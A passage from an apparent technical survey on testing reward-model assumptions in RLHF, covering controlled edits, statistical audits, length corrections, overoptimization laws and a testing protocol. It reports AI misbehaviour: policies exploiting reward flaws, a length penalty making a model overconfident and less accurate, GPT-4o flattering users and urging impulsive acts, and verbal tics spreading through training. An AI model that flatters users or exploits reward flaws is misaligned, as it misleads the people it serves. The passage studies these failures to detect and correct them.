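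The practical benefits so far are modest. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. Correcting a reward model's reliance on one feature may also make it rely more on another that usually accompanies it.

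In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) act on individual neurons instead of one overall direction. They measure five features that a program can count, such as length, exclamation marks and bold text, and find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each. When the reward model scores an answer, they set each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median activity. The effects on accuracy were small. For FsfairX, accuracy on pairs in which the better answer is shorter rose from 77.9% to 78.0%.

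### Edits that should make no difference

The tests so far ask whether a particular feature raises or lowers the score. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, start instead from a list of changes that ought not to matter, and measure how much less sure a reward model becomes of the better answer. They applied ten kinds of edit to RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. Five affect the prompt:

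- quotation marks or other emphasis around the instruction
- extra spaces around punctuation
- a random username at the end
- a random web link at the end
- typing errors

The other five edits change the answers by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, formatting it with headings and lists, translating it, or both translating and formatting it.

The statistical method makes use of the fact that each edited pair has an original to compare it with:

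1. Compute the probability σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)) before and after the edit. The drop is the loss of confidence for that pair.
2. Divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get the effect size. An average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives 0.25.
3. Flip the sign of each drop at random and recompute the test statistic, which is the average drop divided by its standard error. Repeat this B times. If the edit has no systematic effect, a drop is as likely as an equal rise, so the real data should look like the flipped versions.
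4. Count the flipped versions with a statistic at least as large as the real one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). With 40 out of 9,999, it is 0.0041.

Testing each of ten edits on 26 reward models takes 260 tests. If none of the edits had any effect, about 13 tests would still fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Zang and colleagues therefore include a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the problems reported. The standard procedure finds the largest k for which at least k of the L p-values are below 0.05 · k / L. Their version loosens the threshold for groups of edits in which real effects seem to be common.

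On the chat questions, 22 of the 26 models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one edit to the answers, and 15 of those also did so under at least one edit to the prompt. (The paper's text gives 21 for both kinds, but its results table shows 15.) Translation affected all 22, synonyms 20, typing errors in the prompt 11, and lengthening only four. The largest effect of translation, 0.74, was on a model trained on data meant to remove other biases. Models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

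Zang and colleagues infer that reward models may rely on surface wording more than on meaning. The results for translation and synonyms don't establish this, because those edits can also change the quality of an answer. A synonym can be slightly wrong. If someone asks a question in English and gets two answers in another language, both answers are poor, so it seems reasonable for a reward model's preference between them to be weaker. A change in quality is less likely to explain the effect of a random username.

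They also trained two policies with each of ten reward models, five of the steadiest and five of the least steady. One policy was trained on ordinary data and the other on data with similar edits. The less steady the reward model, the more the policy trained on edited data lost to the one trained on ordinary data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, so the relationship among typical reward models is probably weaker.

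### Turning explanations into edits

All of these tests need somebody to name the feature first. As the previous section described, language models can propose features by comparing answers with high and low scores. He and colleagues use edits both to check such proposals and to train the model that makes them. Their method, RewardExplainer, works like this:

1. A language model that has learned from GPT-4o's explanations reads a pair of answers and suggests behaviours that might explain the gap in scores, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".
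2. Another language model finds the passages where the two answers differ in that behaviour. It drops the suggestion if there are none.
3. It edits those passages, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one.
4. The reward model scores both edited answers. A suggestion passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
5. Suggestions that pass become the preferred examples in a further round of training, and suggestions that fail become the rejected ones.

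On FsfairX, this feedback raised the share of suggestions that passed in both directions from 32% to 48% for one explainer, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. An earlier method that edits answers along a fixed list of attributes reached 21%.

Two of the paper's examples show how hard it is to edit one thing at a time. A muddled answer to "Why can cattle fly?" scored 0.30. When the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front, the score rose to 3.03. The added sentence made the answer more direct, but also made it clearer that the answer is correct. In the second example, the editor made a good answer less direct by moving its conclusion from the beginning to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This is better evidence that directness matters, since the facts stayed the same.

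In the second example, the suggested behaviour was asking what kind of wave the user meant. Adding such a question raised the score by 2.5 points, but the edit also removed an irrelevant question about the moon. Removing a similar request from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

Because He and colleagues compare each edit with the original, accidental improvements like those Reber and colleagues found can affect the results. They get some protection by requiring that adding the behaviour raises the score and that removing it lowers the score. If the editor also corrects typos every time, the corrections raise the score in both cases, which helps a false suggestion pass the first check but makes it more likely to fail the second. Two AI judges rated the edits above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended behaviour, but one of the judges was the model that wrote the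 edits.

The researchers then used suggestions that had passed the test to correct the reward models. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality. One was assertive wording, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect". They inserted these behaviours into rejected answers and trained the reward model on the new pairs. Its accuracy on a benchmark of known exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the additional data.

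### What accuracy benchmarks measure

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In RewardBench 2, for example, a reward model passes a typical question if it scores the best answer above the alternatives. This is a useful test of whether the model can recognise good answers to many kinds of request, but the result depends only on the order of the scores.

A reward model's accuracy can stay the same even when the gaps between its scores change a great deal. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, position and hedging from the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 85.4%, but the average gap between good and bad answers fell from 10.7 points to 5.5. In training with a KL penalty, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight, β, so the two versions could produce quite different policies.

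Accuracy also doesn't show whether the better answer won because of its content or its formatting. RM-Bench addresses this by pairing the same content with different styles. On its easy questions the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on its hard questions the wrong answer does. Shinoda and colleagues report that FsfairX was right on 88% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. They also tried an existing correction that estimates how the score rises with length and subtracts that trend. With the correction, accuracy fell to 60% on the easy questions and rose to 80% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy was 71.3% before and after, although the bias had reversed from favoring the more elaborate style to favoring the plainer one.

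A more accurate reward model also does not necessarily produce a better policy. Shinoda and colleagues tested two reward models on the first RewardBench. One with 70 billion parameters was right 96.6% of the time, and FsfairX was right 86.7% of the time. They had each model label the same kind of training data for Llama 3 8B. The policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter model's labels won 49.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the one trained with FsfairX's labels won 49.7%. After an adjustment for length, the figures were 40.6% and 37.8%.

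### Who decides which preference is correct?

Someone could object that these tests only compare the reward model's preferences with the tester's. A long answer is sometimes better because it explains more, and a cautious one is sometimes better because the question is dangerous. A developer who treats every preference for length or caution as a bias will remove justified preferences as well as unjustified ones.

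Correcting for a suspected preference can also penalise responses that deserve a high score. The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character. When Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 95.1% to 93.5% where the longer one was. One of the six behaviours that He and colleagues trained against is adding a precise statement of uncertainty. In their example, the added figure, "roughly 80–90% confidence", has no basis, so the penalty is fair. But if a reward model learned to penalise such statements in general, it would also mark down a forecast whose uncertainty somebody had calculated.

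The objection is weaker against measuring a feature's effect than against judging whether that effect is a flaw. RATE estimates how many points a feature adds, and people who disagree about whether it should add any can still agree on the estimate. Some judgments also require very little agreement about values. Fein and colleagues allow length to affect the reward, as long as it doesn't make a wrong solution beat a correct one. Similarly, someone who doubts that a direct answer is always at least as good as a hedged one can still accept that a hedged correct answer should beat a direct wrong one. The 22.6-point drop concerns only that weaker claim.

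It also helps to test whether a correction might destroy a preference the reward model should keep. Kim, Oh and Lee train reward models on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with different content but similar lengths. These pairs could also be used for this test. A reward model that ignored both length and content would do well on the first kind and fail on the second.

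To test for a preference for caution, a developer can vary the situation as well as the answer. For example, they can ask the ibuprofen question once for a healthy adult taking no other medicine and once for someone taking blood pressure tablets, then subtract the direct answer's score from the cautious answer's score in each case. If the cautious answer leads by 0.5 points for the healthy adult and 0.4 for the person taking tablets, the reward model scores caution higher regardless of the risk. If it trails by 0.6 points for the healthy adult and leads by 0.4 for the person taking tablets, the reward model scores caution higher only when the risk is greater. Someone who wants short answers and someone who wants careful ones will disagree about how large each difference should be, but they can agree that it should be larger for the person taking tablets.

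There may be no such shared requirement for choosing between lists and paragraphs. In that case, the test can show how strongly the reward model prefers one format, but the developers must still decide whether they want that preference.

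## Testing whether an assumption changes the trained policy

Editing an answer to add or remove a feature shows how many points the feature adds to the score, but not how often a trained policy will use it, because the same bonus can change one policy a lot and another very little.

### How a small bonus takes over

Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers to a prompt have some feature, and the reward model gives those answers a bonus of 0.5 points. This is a mild preference, equivalent to 62% of annotators choosing the answer with the feature when everything else is equal. Suppose also that the rest of the reward is independent of the feature. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), so the rest of the reward cancels. A feature with frequency p and bonus b ends up with frequency

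q = p · exp(b/β) / [1 − p + p · exp(b/β)].

With β = 0.1, exp(b/β) is about 148, and the feature's frequency rises from 10% to 94%. With β = 0.5, exp(b/β) is 2.7, and the frequency rises only to 23%.

The feature reaches half of all answers when b = β · log((1 − p)/p). The table shows how large a bonus that takes.

| Frequency in the starting model | Bonus needed, β = 0.1 | Bonus needed, β = 0.5 |
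|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 2.30 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 6.91 |

Whether an assumption changes the trained policy depends on the combination of reward, starting model and training pressure, so a developer who reuses a reward model with a different starting model or a smaller β has to test the assumption again.

The calculation changes if the feature is related to the rest of the reward. Suppose every answer with the feature scores 0.5 points lower on the rest of the reward. The bonus offsets this, so the feature stays at 10%. Someone who compared the policy before and after training would conclude that the bonus had no effect. Yet with β = 0.1, a policy trained without the bonus would use the feature in only 0.07% of its answers. To find out what the bonus does, we have to compare a policy trained with it to one trained without it.

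### Removing the assumption

To test directly whether a suspected assumption changes the trained policy, developers make a second version of the reward without that assumption, optimise against both versions in the same way, and compare the resulting answers.

Researchers can change the reward in several ways. If the assumption is a fixed bonus, they can subtract it. They can remove a direction from the reward model's activations, as Fein and colleagues did, or change the training labels, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals. They can also replace the assumption with a better one, for example by giving a bonus for confidence only to correct answers. Replacing the assumption tests whether the difference between the two assumptions matters, so it can change the policy little even when removing the bonus entirely changes it a lot.

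In theory, removing a fixed bonus b for a feature divides the odds of that feature on a single prompt by exactly exp(b/β), whether or not the feature is related to the rest of the reward. If the actual change is very different, either the bonus estimated from the edits is wrong or training ended far from the theoretical optimum.

Best-of-n sampling takes the least compute of the ways to optimise against both rewards, and it requires no training. The starting model writes, say, 16 answers per prompt, and the test compares the answers that score highest under each version of the reward. The selected answers are limited to what the starting model wrote. If 10% of its answers have the feature, 19% of sets of 16 contain none that do, so best-of-16 can't raise the frequency above 81%. Reaching the 94% in the earlier example would take at least 27 answers per prompt, even if the reward always favoured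 one with the feature. A change under best-of-n is therefore a good reason to worry, but stronger training could still change the policy when best-of-n doesn't.

Retraining is more expensive but closer to what developers will do. Whether or not they retrain, developers need to check more than the feature they changed.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model from the Skywork family, built on Llama 3.1 8B. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and ran a common reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, for 600 steps with β = 0.02. To discourage long answers, they changed the reward to

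r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100.

The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. With λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
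| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became more confident, and its confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right. It lost 15 points of accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions answered in free text. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only with MMLU would have missed the loss. How often the policy gave in to users who disagreed with it didn't change significantly.

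Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model. This is good evidence that the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias makes the policy exploit another. The penalty discourages hedges because they add length, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

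The experiment doesn't fully establish that explanation. Shorter answers might also be less accurate because the model has less room to recall facts before committing to an answer, regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. Repeating the runs with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would separate the two explanations. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the reward model's bias towards length. Fein and colleagues had found that recent Skywork models tend to underrate long correct answers, so the penalty may have been correcting a bias that no longer existed.

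Length is also related to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour these answers too, although agreement didn't increase in the training experiment.

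### Where the pressure on a feature comes from

The formula for the trained policy shows how removing one preference can move another feature. Write φ for a feature and increase 1/β gradually from zero, which corresponds to stronger and stronger training. For a single prompt, the average of φ then changes at the rate

d(average of φ) / d(1/β) = Cov(φ, r),

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers. If the reward is a weighted sum, r = a · length + b · confidence + w · accuracy, the pressure on confidence has three parts:

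a · Cov(confidence, length) + b · Var(confidence) + w · Cov(confidence, accuracy).

Suppose longer answers tend to be less confident, so the first covariance is negative. As long as the reward favours length, the first part lowers confidence. Removing the preference for length removes this effect, so confidence rises even though its own weight b is unchanged.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar purpose. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it across different training pipelines and models. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits. If developers knew which pressure was spreading such a trait, they could change that pressure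 instead of penalising the trait once it had appeared. Arguments about these causes have so far been mostly qualitative, and measurements would let people test them.

One way to check whether a reward term causes a behavior is to remove the term and retrain the policy. If the length term is holding confidence down, confidence should rise without it.

### Why checking the reward model is not enough

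Developers usually check a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers such as a benchmark. But the correction takes effect on the policy-induced distribution, the answers the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues show how much worse a correction can work on those answers than on the audit set.

Developers typically correct a reward model by finding the weighted sum of features that best matches its reward on the audit answers, then subtracting the part due to the unwanted feature. If length has a weight of 0.02 points per token, they subtract 0.02 points for each token. This subtraction guarantees that measuring the weight again on the same answers gives exactly zero. The best-fitting weight need not be zero on the trained policy's answers, which may be quite different.

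Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward went up and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious here if it provides no information about the true reward of the audit answers, given the prompt and the other features.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
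|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell if we take factual accuracy as a stand-in for the true reward.

Their main theorem is that no score computed from the audit answers can reliably distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every audit answer. They prove this with four cases that have the same audit answers, rewards, correction and β. Only the starting model differs, and each case has a different outcome.

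Suppose, for example, that an answer has only three features: length, confidence and accuracy, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is accuracy, but the reward model adds up all three. We remove length from the reward and train with β = 1. If confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, the averages change as follows.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
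|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The correlations are those in the starting model's answers. Average length falls by 1 in every row, so the correction always seems to have worked. The audit scores are also identical, because the audit answers didn't come from any of these starting models.

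This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that audits are useless or how often a correction that passes an audit turns out badly. It also assumes that the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting model, as they usually do in benchmarks. With enough answers from the starting model, a developer could weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. This works poorly when β is small, because the estimate then depends on a few high-scoring answers.

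The choice of audit answers can also change the correction. Suppose the score falls with length among short answers and rises with length among long ones. An audit set of short answers then gives length a negative weight, and subtracting this weight adds a bonus for length. With an audit set of long answers, the correction penalizes length instead. In a simulation with such a curved reward, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average of the targeted feature in the audit set, and the outcome switched from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

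A second theorem states what would be enough to tell the outcomes apart. If developers know the true reward and the features of the answers from both trained policies, they can classify the correction properly. The theorem assumes that:

- the rewards and features are bounded on the starting model's answers,
- no feature is redundant given the others,
- each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, and
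- the developers know which features are spurious.

The outcomes are defined by changes in the true reward and the features, so measuring those changes unsurprisingly identifies the outcomes. The theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. Its assumptions are hard to meet, because nobody has the true reward for open-ended requests, and features that count things in the text can't vary freely at a fixed length. For example, a five-character answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks.

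### What published corrections have shown

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to test two published corrections for length on five reward models. One removes a direction from the activations. The other fits a smooth curve to score as a function of length and subtracts it from the score.

The correlation between score and length across all prompts mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Only the second kind affects the policy, because best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, the curve-fitting method reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.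 On school mathematics, all five reward models tended to score longer answers higher after the correction.

The effects on quality were mixed. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. Math accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Removing a direction from the activations worked better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

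The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though two of these drops appeared only in the new tests. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained policy or in answers chosen by the reward, but did not report changes across a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy improved. None of the 30 had enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation, and none measured the confidence of the policy's answers.

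The survey shows that a developer who wants to use one of these methods can't rely on the published evidence to rule out side effects. This doesn't mean that all 30 corrections failed. The researchers set the standard themselves, and most of the surveyed work came before it. The 30 include the earlier paper by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, which they judged by the same standard.

### How the amount of training changes the result

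A test that compares two policies at a single point in training can give the wrong answer, because a reward may be a good measure of quality early in training and a bad one later. The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and checked how the gold score changed.

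The gold score first rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π₀),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, and beyond about 148 the policy is worse than the starting model. The reward that the policy is trained on gives no warning of this.

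A gold model makes the experiment practical, but it is itself a reward model, so the gold score will not expose an assumption that all reward models share. The effect of dataset size is also unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the size without finding a clean law.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it did not prevent quality from eventually declining and may have made the decline worse. A developer who tested the correction only early in training would miss the decline.

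Low average error doesn't protect against such a decline either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, proves that bounding a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best one available.

For instance, suppose that once in a million answers the starting model invents a precise but dangerous dosing schedule. The reward model scores this answer 3 points above the others, though it is really 10 points worse, and makes no other mistakes. Its average error on the starting model's answers is 0.000013 points, and a test set of 100,000 answers would probably not contain the mistake. But with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the dangerous answer almost every time and loses about 10 points, while with β = 0.5 it gives that answer 0.04% of the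 time and loses 0.004 points.

Real training might never find an answer this rare. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy happens to write, and the proofs in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* help to show how slowly it starts. They bound an answer's growth using the square of its current probability times its lead over the average score. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, plain gradient steps and no KL penalty, the frequency p of the higher-scoring answer grows at a rate proportional to

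p² · (1 − p)² · (score gap).

The frequency of an answer that starts at 1% therefore grows about 80 times more slowly, in percentage points per step, than that of one that starts at 10%. An assumption that would dominate the policy at the theoretical optimum may have no visible effect after a short training run but a clear one after a longer run.

An accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly if the score gap in this formula is small. Even if the ranking is perfect, training takes ten times as long with a gap of 0.1 points as with a gap of 1 point. Lamparth and colleagues mention a related finding by Ivison and colleagues (2024), in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

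This matters for removal tests because removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores. If the corrected reward has a smaller spread, the policy will move less, and every feature will seem less important. Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the corrected reward to its original spread. Another safeguard is to compare the two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

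### A protocol for the confidence assumption

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the trained policy depends on the assumption that confident medical answers are better. Controlled edits show that confidence adds 0.3 points to the reward, the starting model is confident in 30% of its answers, and β is 0.1. If the rest of the reward is independent of confidence, the formula predicts that training will raise this share to 90%.

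1. **Set the limits in advance.** Decide how large a change would matter, for example 5 percentage points in the share of confident answers and a much smaller change in the share with a medical error. List the other features to measure, including at least length, agreement with the user and how well confidence matches correctness.
2. **Build the comparison rewards.** One is the original. Another subtracts 0.3 points from confident answers and is rescaled to the original spread. A third is a control, which adds 0.3 points to the original reward for something harmless that is about as common, such as ending with a question.
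3. **Start with best-of-n.** Draw 64 answers to each of several hundred medical questions and let each reward choose from the same answers. If removing the bonus already changes the choices by more than the limit, the assumption is load-bearing for best-of-64, and probably for stronger training too.
4. **Retrain.** Train policies on each reward with several random seeds, using two starting models from different families. Save them at several KL divergences, up to the largest that the developer expects to use.
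5. **Judge the answers.** Have pharmacists check them for errors without knowing which policy wrote them. Include questions on which a confident answer would be wrong.
6. **Try a partial correction.** Repeat the training with only half the bonus removed. If removing all of it makes the answers worse but removing half makes them better, the correction was too strong. If every amount makes them worse, confidence probably carried some useful information.

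The number of seeds affects how small a change the developer can rule out. Suppose the share of confident answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With four seeds per reward, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 5.2 points either way, so even if the two averages were identical, the developer could not rule out a change of 5 points. With eight seeds, the interval extends about 3.2 points either way.

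Lamparth and colleagues handle noise differently, counting a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a small, noisy study will find fewer side effects than a large one. It is safer to require the change's whole confidence interval to lie within limits chosen beforehand.

| Result of removing the bonus | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Confidence falls by more than the limit | The assumption is load-bearing |
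| Confidence barely changes, but errors or another feature change by more than the limit | The assumption is load-bearing through its side effects |
| All intervals lie within the limits, and the control feature became more common as predicted | The assumption is not load-bearing for these starting models and this amount of training |
| Some intervals extend beyond the limits, or the control feature did not change | The test is inconclusive |

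The control matters for the third result because if a planted bonus of 0.3 points has no effect, training was too weak to reveal the effect of the real bonus. If the assumption does change the trained policy, the developer still has to check whether it is false.

This protocol can miss assumptions that have the same effect on the policy. For example, the reward model might have both a direct bonus for confidence and a preference for short answers that also favours confidence. If either is enough to make nearly all answers confident, removing just one would change little. Only removing both would show that the policy depends on them. Testing every pair of suspected assumptions soon takes a lot of work, since ten assumptions make 45 pairs.

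Averages can also hide a change. If the policy became more confident about drug interactions and less confident about diet, the overall share might stay the same, so the developer should check each kind of question separately. Rare failures are harder to catch. If pharmacists find no dangerous answers among 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. If the pharmacists also mistake confidence for competence when they are unsure of the facts, they will miss some of the same errors the annotators missed.

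## Failures traced to wrong assumptions in the reward

OpenAI and Google have published accounts of three failures that they blame at least partly on the reward used in training. One reward came from users' ratings, another scored how playful an answer was, and the third case involved a penalty for taking shortcuts. In each case the model learned something the developers didn't want, and their usual tests gave little or no warning.

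### GPT-4o and users' ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This assumes that people rate an answer highly because it is good for them. The assumption is often reasonable, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can rate an answer before they have acted on its advice, and, like the annotators discussed earlier, they sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Users may be even easier to sway than annotators, because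 they rate answers about their own beliefs and plans.

The ratings were one of several changes, which also included better use of memory (what ChatGPT remembers about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the problem. For example, suppose the old reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, 20% of the starting model's answers are flattering, and β = 0.1. Training then reduces the share of flattering answers to about 1%. Now suppose two changes each move the gap by 0.2 points in favour of flattery. With only one of them, the candid answer still leads by 0.1 points, and training reduces the share to 8%. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and training raises the share to 40%.

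OpenAI also ran offline evaluations of the combined model before launch, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and they seemed to like it.

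The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just started using as a reward, so the test was not an independent check. If people rate flattery higher, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

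OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days after the launch, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

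The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was more careful in a longer post a few days later, where it called its explanation an "early assessment" and said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post describes retraining the model without the ratings, which would have separated their effect from that of the other changes.

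### Creature words in the GPT-5 series

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy had instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and to undercut pretension with playful language.

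OpenAI trained the model to follow the Nerdy instructions with a reward meant to encourage that style. The developers assumed that a higher score meant an answer was closer to the personality they wanted, but the reward also gave particularly high scores to answers with creature metaphors. They applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but this did not contain the problem because behaviour learned under one set of instructions can spread to others.

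The usual tests didn't reveal a fault, because no evaluation score collapsed and a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the words still didn't seem common enough to be alarming.

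When GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, OpenAI investigated again and found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. Instructions to be playful could produce whimsical metaphors without extra training, so this difference alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible.

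OpenAI audited the Nerdy reward by having Codex, its coding agent, compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score the answers with either word higher.

This figure shows how widespread the preference was, but not how much mentioning a goblin raised the score. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the mention itself or the answer's playfulness. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again, but it doesn't report doing this.

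The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. During training, creature words became more common in those answers by nearly the same factor as in answers written with the instructions, though they started from a lower level.

The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. If the reward for a prompt doesn't depend on creatures, how often they appear in responses to it should stay the same. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in others. A developer could therefore check every reward used for ordinary conversations, find no preference for creatures, and still end up with a model that mentions them.

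Training on the model's answers made the problem worse. Developers often include a model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The reward made creature words more common in the outputs, some of those outputs became examples, and training on them made the model more likely to use those words. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

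Once a habit is in the starting model, removing the reward that caused it may not remove the habit. If the new reward neither favors nor penalizes goblins, training with a KL penalty doesn't push the model to produce fewer of them.

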